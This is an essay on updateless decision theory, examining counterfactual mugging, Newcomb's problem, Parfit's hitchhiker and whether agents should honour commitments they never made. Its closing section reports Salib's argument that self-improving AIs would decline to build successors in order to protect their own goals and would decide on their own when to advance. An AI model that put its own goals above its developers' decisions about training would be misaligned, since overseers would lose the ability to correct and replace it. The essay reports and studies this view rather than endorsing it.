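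Yudkowsky's point follows from how an updateless agent ranks policies. An agent that gains a piece of information can still follow any policy it could have followed without it, by choosing the same act whatever the information turns out to be. So, judged by the agent's own prior, its best policy with the information is at least as good as its best policy without it. The EDT agent that would pay up to $979,000 not to learn what is in box B can't count on this, because it expects to misuse the knowledge.

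Soto accepted this and called his own picture of frightened agents a caricature. He still claims that an updateless agent must use its prior to decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which information. No rule for making that decision works well for every prior, and an agent that decides wrongly cannot later change its mind.

Yudkowsky and Soto can both be right, because the best policy by an agent's own prior may be a bad one in the world it inhabits. Suppose an agent is certain that Omega's coins are fair on average, when in fact each lands heads 95 per cent of the time. If Omega averages over all possible practice tosses, the agent installs a policy of always paying and expects to gain $450 per game. It actually loses an average of $45 per game (0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45). The agent is willing to watch the practice tosses, but it pays however many of them land heads.

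## Whether wanting to become updateless makes it rational

An agent that rewrites itself to pay Omega does so because it expects the change to be worth $450. Some people draw a further conclusion, that paying is the rational thing to do when Omega asks. In counterfactual mugging, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Before the toss, it is rational for the agent to install a policy of paying on heads.
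2. When the coin lands heads and the rewritten agent pays, it is making a decision, which can be rational or irrational.
3. A decision is rational if it carries out a policy that it was rational to install.

It follows that paying on heads is rational. Almost everyone accepts premise 1, as long as the rewrite is reliable and uses few resources. The other two premises need separate support, because the argument about self-modification compares rewrites only by the beliefs the agent holds before the toss. It doesn't establish how we should judge the payment afterwards.

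### Believing that Paris is in Ohio

Premise 3 resembles the principle that a belief is correct if you have good reason to acquire it, which is plainly false. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines that Omega will give you millions if you believe that Paris is in Ohio. It might then be worth making yourself believe it, but the belief would still be mistaken. Carlsmith takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but he offers this example on behalf of people who take two. They can agree that it would be worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction without agreeing that one-boxing is rational.

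A belief has to match the world, and a reward for holding it does not make it more accurate. An act, though, is not true or false and only has to serve what the agent wants. So perhaps nothing in the case of acts corresponds to the Eiffel Tower. But an agent looking at heads can also ask whether handing over $100 will get it what it wants. Judged by its present beliefs, it will not, even though the policy of paying was worth adopting by its beliefs before the toss. We still need a reason to judge the act by the earlier beliefs.

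Fairness is a better ground for excluding the Paris case. Omega pays for the belief itself, and would give nothing to an agent that knew where Paris was but otherwise behaved like one that didn't know. A defender can therefore restrict premise 3 to fair problems, which excludes the Paris case but keeps counterfactual mugging. The restriction also has some independent justification, because a fair problem rewards the conduct whose rationality is in dispute.

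Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that this appeal to fairness succeeds. His example is Newcomb's Revenge, a reversed problem in which a demon rewards two-boxers. Defenders of one-boxing may call this unfair, but he replies that the ordinary problem favours one-boxers in the same way. He is right by the usual definition of fairness, which both problems meet. A defender could tighten the definition so that only the agent's conduct in the problem at hand may affect the payoff. But in counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, Omega pays for what the agent would have done on heads, a situation the agent is not in. Counterfactual mugging therefore passes the tighter test only if both sides of the coin belong to one problem, and someone could equally treat Newcomb's problem and its reversal as one problem.

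A reader of Schwarz's essay defends one-boxing on the grounds that problems like Newcomb's are far more common than problems like Newcomb's Revenge. The reader points out that people constantly judge our characters before deciding whether to trust us, and hardly anyone behaves like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and each other, so fewer of these everyday cases may be Newcomb problems than the reader supposes. In any case, the frequency of each problem is a reason to install one policy rather than another, which supports premise 1, but it is not a basis for judging the later act.

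Even a perfectly fair problem can make premise 3 hard to accept. In a case that Carlsmith calls Deterrence, aliens want to conquer the world intact, and you have a button that would destroy it. They will invade unless they predict that you would respond by pressing the button. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to you, enslavement 10 and death 0, and the aliens predict correctly 99 per cent of the time. Then your two policies have these values:

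- press if they invade: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99
- do not press: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9

It is clearly rational to install the policy of pressing. But if the aliens make a mistake and invade anyway, pressing gets you 0 and not pressing gets you 10. Premise 3 implies that it would still be rational to destroy the world, even though it is too late to deter the invasion. A defender of the premise has to say that this is a small drawback of a very good policy, but many people would rather reject the premise.

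### A theory that recommends its own replacement

The main reason to accept premise 3 is that the alternative looks incoherent. A causal agent that follows its theory perfectly would, by that theory's own standards, do better to stop following it. Meacham thinks this counts against a theory, unless the agent expects to forget something, change its values or lapse from the theory. None of these exceptions applies in counterfactual mugging, where the agent will remember everything, want money as much as before and follow its theory perfectly unless it modifies itself.

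A causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that rewriting the code and handing over $100 are different acts with different effects, so it is consistent to endorse the first and reject the second.

To get a contradiction, we have to add a principle connecting the two. One candidate, which Schwarz considers in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, is that you should be able to rationally carry out any plan you could rationally choose. He finds that some forms of CDT violate this principle. But he is discussing situations in which the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between the choices, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent learns how the coin fell. Someone could therefore accept the principle for the situations Schwarz considers and still refuse to pay Omega.

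A defender might answer that when the agent chose to pay on heads, it knew exactly what its situation on heads would be, so its later self has not discovered anything that the earlier self overlooked. This seems true, and it distinguishes the case from ordinary changes of mind. But the earlier self also gave weight to a possible prize on tails, and the later self knows that it can no longer win that prize. The two sides disagree about whether the later self should still give weight to it.

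Moral philosophers call the same difficulty *self-effacement*. A theory is self-effacing if it tells people not to be guided by it. Utilitarianism may be self-effacing, if people who constantly calculate the general happiness produce less of it than people who don't. In Shlegeris's *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), a question-and-answer thread with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one participant says that philosophers usually treat self-effacement as a fairly weak reason to reject a moral theory. The participant distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. CDT could be the correct criterion even if it told nearly everyone to use some other procedure.

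This suggests a compromise in which philosophers look for the criterion and AI researchers look for the procedure. Another participant rejects it and says researchers around the institute also care mainly about the criterion. Schwarz would keep the two questions separate. In his essay on functional decision theory, he agrees that an engineer could reasonably ask which decision rule would earn an agent the most utility over its lifetime. But he thinks the answer depends on the environment, since someone might deliberately punish agents that follow a particular theory. He also doesn't think the answer would settle what an agent ought to do once it is facing a blackmailer.

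### Saving the cost of a commitment

In the thought experiment *Parfit's hitchhiker*, you are dying in the desert with no cash when a selfish driver finds you. He predicts people extremely well, and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will withdraw $10,000 there and give it to him. Once you arrive, he can't make you pay. CDT and EDT agents would both refuse to pay at that point, so he usually leaves them in the desert.

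Carlsmith says that in the desert he would gladly set up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay. But then why not skip the bomb and simply pay? A bomb may not be available, and the ability to make and keep commitments is useful everywhere. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays Omega without having to rewrite itself saves the cost of the rewrite, which could be up to $450.

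DiGiovanni replies with an example in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that she burn $5. She doesn't, because you are already safe and burning the money would achieve nothing. DiGiovanni thinks your later self is in the same position. A bomb would give that self a reason to pay, but your earlier self's wish for it to pay does not.

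But the comparison leaves out the prediction. If the driver had rescued you only because he expected your mother to burn the money, people who think you should pay would probably think she should burn it. The example shows how odd paying looks once you are in the city, but it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether to judge the choice from there.

One might instead blame the hitchhiker's predicament on the inability to make a binding commitment. Arntzenius and colleagues defended standard decision theory in this way when they discussed Eve and the apple. Meacham calls the defence the *Binding Principle*, which says that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He rejects it because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem. Similarly, a theory that gives bad advice to ignorant agents isn't excused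 because omniscient agents would have done fine. He would excuse a theory if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can, including one that tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do.

Soares, in *Notes on can you control the past*, gives a more direct argument for paying the driver. Critics say that paying violates Will MacAskill's principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, on which an agent certain of what each option would bring should take the one with the highest payoff. At the cash machine, you seem certain to be $10,000 richer if you walk away. Soares denies that this option exists. If the driver predicts accurately, nobody reaches the city and then refuses to pay, just as nobody defects while an exact copy cooperates. He concludes that the real choice is between losing $10,000 and dying in the desert.

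Drivers make mistakes, so Soares divides the problem into two cases. Let *c* be the chance that the driver reasoned correctly about you, and let *L* be the value of your life in dollars. In the first case, walking away means that you die in the desert, and in the second it saves you $10,000. You should therefore pay if

*cL* > $10,000.

If your life is worth $1 million to you, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough.

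Carlsmith suggested avoiding this problem by reasoning that you can see you are in the city, so walking away would just make the driver's prediction wrong. Soares replies that this treats the driver's accuracy as something you control. He adds that an agent that reasons this way isn't reflectively consistent, because before the driver made the prediction, it would pay to become an agent that pays the driver.

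That last remark uses the argument about self-modification as an objection to a rival. But Soares's main argument does not depend on premise 3, because it is meant to show that paying is the better act when you are standing at the machine. This main argument also gives less support for paying in counterfactual mugging. On heads, Omega asks for $100 whatever it expects the agent to do, so refusing is consistent with everything the agent has seen. Paying is justified only if the agent still cares about a prize on tails after learning that the coin landed heads.

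### Whether a bound agent decides anything

Schwarz accepts that an agent should bind itself to take one box if it can do so before the prediction. He is even somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent must have this ability. But he rejects premise 2. He argues that binding turns the agent's future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision based on its own information and goals. So a rational agent may end up taking one box, but it cannot rationally *decide* to.

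This fits an agent that has installed a table of responses and only looks up the entry for heads. It is a worse fit for an agent that has installed the updateless rule and has to work out what to do. That agent considers the possible acts, calculates the expected utility of each and chooses the act with the highest. If it isn't deciding because it is only running the code it was left with, then no program decides anything, since an unmodified CDT program is also only running its code.

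Schwarz can answer that whether an agent decides depends on which beliefs it uses, not on whether it runs code. He describes a decider as acting on the information it has at the time, while an updateless agent ranks its responses by older beliefs, so the two programs do differ. But if we define a decision as a choice ranked by current beliefs, updateless agents fail to decide by definition, and disagreeing about premise 2 becomes another way of disagreeing about updating.

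He also considers how someone might extend the idea of binding. We could bind ourselves in advance to act, in any problem, the way agents who do well in that problem are disposed to act. It would then be natural to say that we choose these acts deliberately, because such agents do well. He thinks several non-standard theories, including functional decision theory, arise in this way, and he raises Newcomb's Revenge against them too.

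Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining disagreement is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of agent that pays, and that an agent should commit to paying if it can. Some people then call the payment rational, and others call it an irrational act caused by a disposition that is rational to have. An agent that really has rewritten itself pays either way, so it is hard to see what other difference the choice of words makes.

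### Earlier and later selves as separate deciders

DiGiovanni rejects premise 3 for a general reason taken from Brian Hedden. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (a time-slice is a person at one moment), Hedden argues that what you ought to believe now does not depend directly on what you believed at other times. On his view, your past beliefs matter only through their effects on your present state of mind, and your opinions about your own past and future beliefs should play the same role as your opinions about other people's beliefs.

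In one of Hedden's examples, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden argues that we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because we only need to know what evidence she has.

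That paper is about belief, and DiGiovanni uses the same idea to criticize updatelessness. On this view, the agent before the toss and the agent after it are two deciders who want the same things but have different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one if it can. If it only forms an intention, the later one is no more obliged to follow that intention than you are to follow a social norm because someone else has endorsed it. Together they may do worse than they could have, but neither was choosing the whole sequence of acts.

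DiGiovanni's essay considers several objections, mostly about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One is that you can be confident your later self will take one box because it will see that this is rational. That assumes the conclusion, since by its own beliefs the later self would gain $1,000 by taking both. Another is that your later self wants the million as much as you do. It does, but once it can see what is in the box, its choice cannot make the million any more likely to be there. A third is that your later self is choosing a policy, and taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. It makes the most money according to a prior that is still uncertain about the box, and ranking policies by that prior is already updateless.

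Meacham makes the opposite complaint. People ask him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, the question assumes that standard decision theory is right. If his own theory is right, an agent that follows it is already doing what is reasonable given its current beliefs. So each side can accuse the other of assuming what it needs to prove. Meacham would choose the theory that gives more intuitive answers overall, but people's intuitions differ. DiGiovanni, for example, struggles to imagine seeing the open boxes and feeling worse about taking both.

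Ordinary plans seem to count against treating each moment's self as a new decider. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball is hit. They argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that a decision is an extended process and a rational person's intentions are coherent over time. DiGiovanni discusses a similar objection and replies that usually either nothing relevant changes between the intention and the act, or the intention already settles what the person will do. Neither holds in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns what is in the box and still has a choice to make. People do keep promises and go to the gym when they would rather not, but then conscience or momentum gives the later self its own reasons to act.

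Refuting Hedden would not establish premise 3. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that an agent whose evidence has deteriorated should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported. He therefore thinks the past can directly affect what it is rational to believe, which Hedden denies, but he still rejects updateless choice. Someone who agrees with Hedden doesn't have to follow CDT either. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay describes a time-slice agent that recognizes logical dependence. It takes one box when box B is opaque, but takes both when it can see inside, and it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

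DiGiovanni concedes that it might be reasonable to convince yourself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. Time-slice rationality is a standard for what counts as doing well, and an agent might do best by that standard if it believed in a different one. But people may apply the belief where it brings no benefit, for instance where no earlier self existed to want the commitment. They may also mistake intentions for commitments. Someone who resolves to pay but could still decide otherwise may fail to convince a good predictor that they will pay, and will then have given up money for nothing. A program that has replaced the part of itself that would have decided otherwise does not have this problem.

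### Trusting a theory to choose its successor

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant gave two reasons for finding "son of X" an unsatisfying object of study. First, it is opaque. To predict what it will do, you have to work out what X would turn into, and you will probably understand the result much less well than you understand X. Second, it is unmotivated. If you had good reasons of your own to like that procedure, you would probably have named it instead of describing it in terms of X. Your reasons for choosing X are not automatically reasons to favour what X would install.

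Paul Christiano replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself. If we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway, because X will make many other decisions. On this view, we have no more need to reason about son of X than about anything else X might choose to do. Christiano agreed that son of X is unsatisfying to think about, but did not see why that made building X a problem. He thought starting with a poor decision theory would have some drawbacks, but that other problems in building safe AI were much more pressing.

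Christiano's reply depends only on premise 1. We can let X install a successor because we trust X, without claiming that the successor's acts are rational by any other standard. A causal decision theorist could accept this and still hold that the rewritten agent acts irrationally when it pays Omega.

But trust in X can be partial. Designers might trust a CDT agent to choose investments and still not trust it with retro blackmail, where it would pay almost $50 million to remain an easy target. To know how far to trust it to choose a successor, they would have to work out what son of CDT does in such cases, the task Garrabrant found so opaque.

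## Acting on commitments the agent wishes it had made earlier

Some people think an agent should keep the commitments it would have made, as well as those it made. Suppose an agent learns at 10am that it will play counterfactual mugging that day for the usual sums, but has no way to bind itself. At 11am Omega tosses the coin, and the agent sees it land heads. At noon the agent gains the power to rewrite itself. At 1pm Omega asks for the $100.

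At 10am the agent would have agreed to pay, because the policy was then worth $450.

### The rewrite at noon

By noon the agent gives heads a probability of 1. Take any rewrite it might make, and let *k* be the chance that the rewrite leads it to pay at 1pm. On tails, Omega would have awarded the $1,000 with the same chance. By the agent's noon beliefs, the rewrite is therefore worth

1 × (−$100*k*) + 0 × $1,000*k* = −$100*k*

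in this game. This is highest when *k* is zero, which is also what the agent gets by leaving itself alone. It makes no difference whether the rewrite is a complete policy, a single instruction or a contract with a fine attached. An EDT agent gets the same answer, because installing payment is no evidence that the coin it saw land heads really landed tails. A little doubt doesn't help either. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it misread the coin, paying is worth 0.001 × $1,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$98.90.

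So the argument from self-modification gives this agent no reason to pay. The agent does have a reason to become updateless, but using the prior it has at noon. It will pay in games whose coins it has not yet seen, but not in this one.

The agent at noon may not wish it had bound itself at 10am, because that commitment would now cost it $100. A CDT agent looking at an opaque box in Newcomb's problem does have something to regret, because an earlier commitment would probably have filled the box. If it acts as though it had made that commitment, it will usually find the million. In the mugging, an agent that acts as though it never made the commitment keeps its $100 and gives up nothing it could still have won.

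Anyone who thinks the agent should pay at 1pm therefore needs some other reason.

### Omega's model runs the same algorithm

One such reason is logical dependence. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would do on heads, and an accurate model of the agent must give the same answer as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that reasons like this in retro blackmail, where the agent can count on the researcher's copy of it to reach the same conclusion. But there the researcher consults the copy, and the result decides whether the researcher releases the virus. In counterfactual mugging, Omega needs the model's answer only on tails, so once the coin has landed heads, no money depends on whether the agent's answer matches the model's. Logical dependence then gives the agent a reason to pay only if tails should keep some weight after the agent has seen heads.

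A small change to the game removes the need for that assumption. In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and pays $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $900 on either outcome, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

Suppose an EDT agent has seen heads and assigns probability *m* to its answers on the two sides matching. It values paying at $1,000*m* − $100 and refusing at $1,000(1 − *m*), so it pays if *m* is more than 0.55. It can pay even when it is certain of heads, because there is a real prize on heads. A CDT agent refuses, since it can no longer affect Omega's prediction. Some people take this game to show that updateful reasoning fails by its own standards, because the refuser does worse however the coin lands. That seems a fair complaint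 against updateful CDT. It is less clear how it bears on the original game, where a refuser does better than a payer if both see heads.

### The agent may be the simulation

Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent in detail, including the sight of the coin landing heads and the request for money. The agent at 1pm then has to consider that it may be inside the simulation. If Omega runs the simulation only on tails, the agent might reasonably think it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying gains the real agent $1,000 if this one is the simulation and costs $100 if it is not, so it is worth

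½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450,

exactly what the policy was worth at 10am.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* uses this reasoning to argue that CDT and EDT agents should take one box even when they can see what both contain. In one set-up, the agent has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. A much smaller chance would be enough to justify one-boxing there, because one-boxing in the simulation multiplies the final payoff by a thousand. In the mugging, the prize is only ten times the price, so the chance must be more than 1 in 11 to justify paying.

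As in Newcomb's problem, this works only if Omega runs a detailed simulation and the agent cares about the real agent's money. It also changes the example, because an agent that might be simulated cannot be certain that the real coin landed heads. If the simulation also covers noon, the agent could conclude from its beliefs at noon that it is worth rewriting itself to pay. It would then be updating in the ordinary way and reaching a different answer because its beliefs are different.

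Soares and Fallenstein describe something that sounds similar. They write that an agent that ignores the news of a virus when choosing its policy acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only the blackmailer's prediction. But the agent doesn't have to be uncertain about this. An updateless agent with a 10am prior pays at 1pm even if it is quite sure that it is real.

### Games still to come

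An agent that expects to meet Omega again has a good reason to become one that pays. But if it changes at noon, it can still make an exception for the coin it has already seen, which saves it $100 compared with paying in every game.

The exception might cost the agent money later if future predictors go by its record. Suppose there will be one more game, and refusing today lowers by *d* the chance that Omega predicts payment in that game. Refusing then costs the agent ½ × *d* × $1,000 = $500*d* in expected winnings, so the agent should pay today if *d* is more than 0.2. With ten more games, it should pay if *d* is more than 0.02. But a predictor that reads the agent's code will see that the exception covers only one coin, and *d* will be zero.

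People who discuss these problems are in a better position than the agent, since they haven't yet seen the coin in any mugging they may face. A reader of Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) imagines two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who hear about Newcomb's problem and see that they should commit to taking one box. Alice suggests committing now. Bob thinks they are unlikely to meet that exact problem, so they set about committing themselves for all similar problems. They end up with something close to an updateless theory without doubting CDT. Like son of CDT, though, they would take both boxes if Omega had made its prediction before their conversation.

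In *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, Elias Schmied turns the same idea into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied considers it a tautology that making this commitment is worthwhile, which is nearly true for problems that lie ahead. But an agent at noon can choose between a great commitment that includes today's coin and one that leaves it out, and it expects to be $100 better off with the second. Schmied's illustration avoids this difficulty because the hero makes the great commitment before going into the desert, and is thankful for it once safe in the city.

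One defender of paying accepts that an agent may refuse a few muggings before it learns better, and insists only that it shouldn't refuse forever. That may be the right attitude to a learning agent, but in taking it the defender concedes the case at 1pm.

### The designer's wishes and loyalty to an earlier self

The designer's wishes don't settle whether the agent should pay, because they depend on what the designer knows. A designer who wrote the code at 9am, hoping the agent would make money, had good reason to make it pay. If the designer had done so, the agent would have been committed from the start. At 1pm, a designer who has seen heads would rather keep the $100, and one who built the agent at 11:30, after watching the toss, would have built it to refuse. To use the designer's wishes as a reason for paying, we have to decide that the early ones count and the late ones don't, which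 is the same question we started with about the agent.

The agent may also pay because its utility still depends on what would have happened had the coin landed tails. Carlsmith replaces the coin with a digit of π partly to discourage one version of this explanation, in which the agent cares about copies of itself in other branches of a quantum universe. Most agents in these examples don't care about the other outcome, and rewriting themselves at noon won't make them care. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov suggests thinking of a CDT agent as one that gradually stops caring about whatever lies outside its future. He says that rewriting itself keeps the agent from losing more of these concerns but doesn't restore the ones it has already lost.

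An agent that is unsure which theory is right might pay as a hedge. Let *c* be its confidence that it ought to judge by its 10am beliefs. Paying is worth $450 if that view is right and loses $100 if it is wrong. The agent should then pay if 450*c* > 100(1 − *c*), which means if *c* is more than about 18 per cent. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same under both theories, which is hard to justify. The calculation can guide an agent that has to act before the argument is settled, but it cannot be used to settle the argument.

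Finally, one could hold that judging from the earlier standpoint is a basic norm that needs no further support. Schmied describes it as being loyal to your past self, and openly acknowledges what it implies in Bomb\*, a case adapted from MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes that Omega left behind. The right-hand box will cover your home in glitter that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box holds a bomb if Omega predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb, and is otherwise empty. Omega gets this wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You see a bomb in the left-hand box.

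Beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of ending in death by burning, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost guarantees an afternoon of cleaning. If the cleaning takes three hours, the left-hand policy is better unless death is worse than three trillion trillion hours of cleaning. Schmied's narrator weeps, calls Omega incompetent, decides there is honour in not betraying a past self, and takes the box with the bomb.

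Losing $100 is much easier to accept, but the norm is the same in both cases. Someone who treats the norm as basic can accept the bomb as well. But they cannot justify the norm by the argument about self-modification, because at noon that argument implies that the agent should refuse.

### Parfit's hitchhiker without the bomb

Discussing Parfit's hitchhiker, Carlsmith asks why you should need a bomb to make you pay when you could learn to keep commitments without one. This is probably the most persuasive case for keeping commitments you never made.

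Carlsmith worries that gratitude and promise-keeping may influence our intuitions. So he suggests replacing the driver with a mean and unconscious AI that wants you to burn the money in the street and destroys itself before you reach the cash machine.

In this version, on the same timetable, the AI studies you in the desert at 11am. At noon, on the road, you gain the power to rewrite yourself, and at 1pm you are standing at the machine. If you had Carlsmith's skill at 11am, the AI foresaw that you would burn the money, so it rescued you, and you didn't need a bomb. If instead you lacked the skill and the AI picked you up by mistake, acquiring the skill at noon would cost you $10,000 and could not get you rescued, since you are already in the car. A CDT or EDT agent that knew all this would not give itself the skill.

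Carlsmith's question is therefore an excellent reason to acquire the skill before you need it, but a weaker reason to act as though you had acquired it if you missed the chance.

Soares denies that walking away is a real option for the hitchhiker at the cash machine. He compares the situation to a strange offer: you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would make the last part of the offer false, so you first need to know what happens to people who do that. In the hitchhiker's case, they die in the desert. Omega's request at 1pm doesn't include a statement about what you will choose.

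Soares thinks that people who pay the driver out of honour are following a rough version of the correct reasoning. But honour usually involves keeping your word. One of Carlsmith's readers asked how paying at the machine could violate Guaranteed Payoffs if an earlier commitment had removed the choice. Carlsmith agreed that it couldn't, "at least in cases where you've actually already made the commitment in question", but added that we usually think people still choose whether to keep a promise. The agent at 1pm has not removed its choice or promised anything.

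### How far back to go

Someone who wants to honour unmade commitments must also say when the agent would have made them, because the time affects what the agent would have committed to. In the example, 10am seems the natural time because the agent knew the rules of the game by then but not how the coin would land.

| Standpoint | What the agent knows | Policy for 1pm |
|---|---|---|
| 10am | The rules but not the coin | Pay |
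| 11:30am | The rules and the coin | Refuse |
| Its creation | Neither | Depends on its first guesses about predictors |
| Before its creation | Nothing | It has no beliefs to judge by |

Now suppose Omega says nothing about the game until 11:30, half an hour after the agent saw the coin. If commitments go back to the moment the agent first became aware of the problem, it should refuse to pay, because by then it knew the coin had landed heads. To recommend paying, we have to imagine an agent that has heard the rules but not seen the coin, and no such agent ever existed. Carlsmith points out that these theories may need a standpoint that nobody has ever occupied, and he doesn't know how we are supposed to pick it out.

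Going further back creates other problems. Carlsmith asks whether you would want to be bound by the policies of your childhood self, who may have belonged to a religion you now reject. If we imagine a superintelligent version of that child instead, we have to decide what it should know and what it should have forgotten. If we go back before birth, we have to ask what an innocent soul about to enter a random world would commit to, and whether it would know even basic arithmetic.

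An agent might go back that far because other agents may have reasoned about it before they made it. In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov imagines a grandfather who decides to have children only if his grandchildren will take one box. A grandchild who counts only commitments made since birth will see no reason to take one box for his sake. After a week of talking to people who work on updateless theories, Wyeth reports that they disagree about the starting point. Wyeth's impression is that the strong and perhaps original view was to start as early as possible, even before the agent's creation.

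Wyeth objects that this means choosing as the agent would have when it knew nothing about the universe, except perhaps what it could work out by pure reason. Any fault in the prior then affects everything the agent does, and Wyeth doubts any prior is safe for this purpose without near-perfect knowledge of our universe. A defender might answer that such an agent is choosing for all mathematically possible worlds at once. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe those worlds are real. Even if they are, agents that tried to serve all of them should lose out in our world to agents that care only about it.

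A more modest proposal is to date the commitments from the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth explains that the agent does not simply make its commitments then because it has too little time to work through every one it might want. Instead, it works each one out later and treats it as though it had been in force all along. Acting on unmade commitments then makes sense as a way of finishing calculations that the young agent would have done if it could. The proposal does not get the agent to pay if it was created at 11:30 with the result of the toss already in its memory.

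Some updateless theories also have the agent act on its earlier beliefs about mathematics. Wyeth considers this much worse and would not build a robot that way, because a mathematical mistake the agent once made could keep it following a foolish strategy forever.

### When no earlier self could have agreed

People sometimes rely on updatelessness even where there was no earlier self. One of DiGiovanni's examples comes from *anthropics*, the study of what you should infer from existing and finding yourself where you do. Some people defend an anthropic view by saying that it saves you from a series of bets that would lose money overall. This argument might persuade someone who could have chosen a betting policy before the series began, but it is weaker if nobody was ever in a position to choose one. As DiGiovanni puts it, no earlier version of you "floated around in a void before knowing whether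 they'd exist".

The agent created at 11:30 is a simple case of this kind. It has always known that the coin landed heads. Someone who tells it that it would have agreed to pay at 10am is describing an imaginary agent with a different memory.

DiGiovanni's other worry, about mistaking an intention for a commitment, applies even when there was an earlier self. Suppose that at 10am the agent resolves to pay but cannot bind itself, and has an 80 per cent chance of sticking to the resolution. Suppose also that this Omega awards the prize on tails only to agents that are at least 90 per cent likely to pay. The agent then gets nothing on tails and loses an average of $80 on heads. Its resolution was therefore worth −$40 at 10am, and it would have done better not to make one.

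An agent can make the same mistake at 1pm. If it pays because it feels committed, it may be giving up $100 for a prize it wouldn't have received even if the coin had landed tails.

### An agent that ignores its own history

Soares avoids these questions about earlier selves by focusing on the algorithm rather than the agent that runs it. A person facing a simple problem usually simplifies it and applies only a small part of their thinking to it, and a predictor or another person may run the same small calculation. Soares imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who cannot predict what you will draw on a whiteboard but can easily predict whether you will take one box. He thinks his decision procedure can control what comes after each place where it runs, including places where it ran before he was born, though he does not think he personally can control the past.

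On this view, it doesn't matter when someone built the agent or when it last changed its code. But for the agent to pay at 1pm, its algorithm must also treat heads as an input to its policy rather than as a known fact. One commenter on Soares's notes to Carlsmith points out that saying you are your algorithm leaves open how much information the algorithm has before it chooses. If it is the algorithm of an agent that has already learned the coin landed heads, it refuses to pay, no matter how many places it runs in.

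Another commenter considers someone who is undecided between CDT and LDT. Suppose Omicron can work out what each theory recommends but cannot predict which one this person will adopt. The person then has no incentive to become an LDT agent that takes one box from Omicron, but does have a reason to become the son of their present, undecided self, which may act differently from a purer LDT agent that doesn't care about its history. The agent at noon is in much the same position. If it had always been an agent that pays regardless of what it has seen, it would not want to change, but given its beliefs at noon, becoming one would cost it $100.

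## Whether real artificial agents would rewrite themselves this way

Soto doubts that superintelligences will just be updateless. Soto has heard people say this to dismiss a problem when discussing how advanced AI systems might deal with one another.

The forecast that a self-modifying AI would become updateless depends on several conditions, which the argument assumes the ideal agent meets. The AI must be able to choose its successor's decision procedure and be confident of getting what it chose. It must expect to meet predictors, or others who respond to its policy, while it can still influence them. It also needs a single set of beliefs by which to compare policies, and the benefits of the rewrite must outweigh its drawbacks.

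Even a small risk of a botched rewrite can outweigh the gain. Suppose an AI expects to play ten games of counterfactual mugging, and rewriting itself to pay would be worth $4,500 in total. Suppose also that it values everything else it hopes to achieve at $10 million, and that a botched rewrite would lose all of that. The rewrite is then worth making only if the chance of botching it is below about 1 in 2,200.

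### Control over the successor

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no line of code that determines how they make decisions. Training adjusts billions of numbers, which together produce the model's behaviour. To become updateless, a language model could add an instruction to its own prompt, but the same numbers would still determine whether it kept following that instruction. To replace its way of making decisions, it would have to retrain itself or build a new system.

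The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. An AI, like a person, has reason to fear a more capable system that wants different things. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips and came to value bending metal into their shape, because that was how it earned the reward. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may find that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The first AI would then regard its successor as a powerful rival that wastes metal, even though the designers would consider it an improvement. The first AI can't easily copy its own goals into the successor, because it may be no better than its designers at finding them among billions of parameters.

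According to Salib, an AI will probably recognize this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can make a successor share its goals. It would therefore choose to stay at roughly human level until it had solved the alignment problem. Progress in AI since 2024 does little to test this prediction, because the prediction concerns what AIs would choose, and developers still decide when to train a new model.

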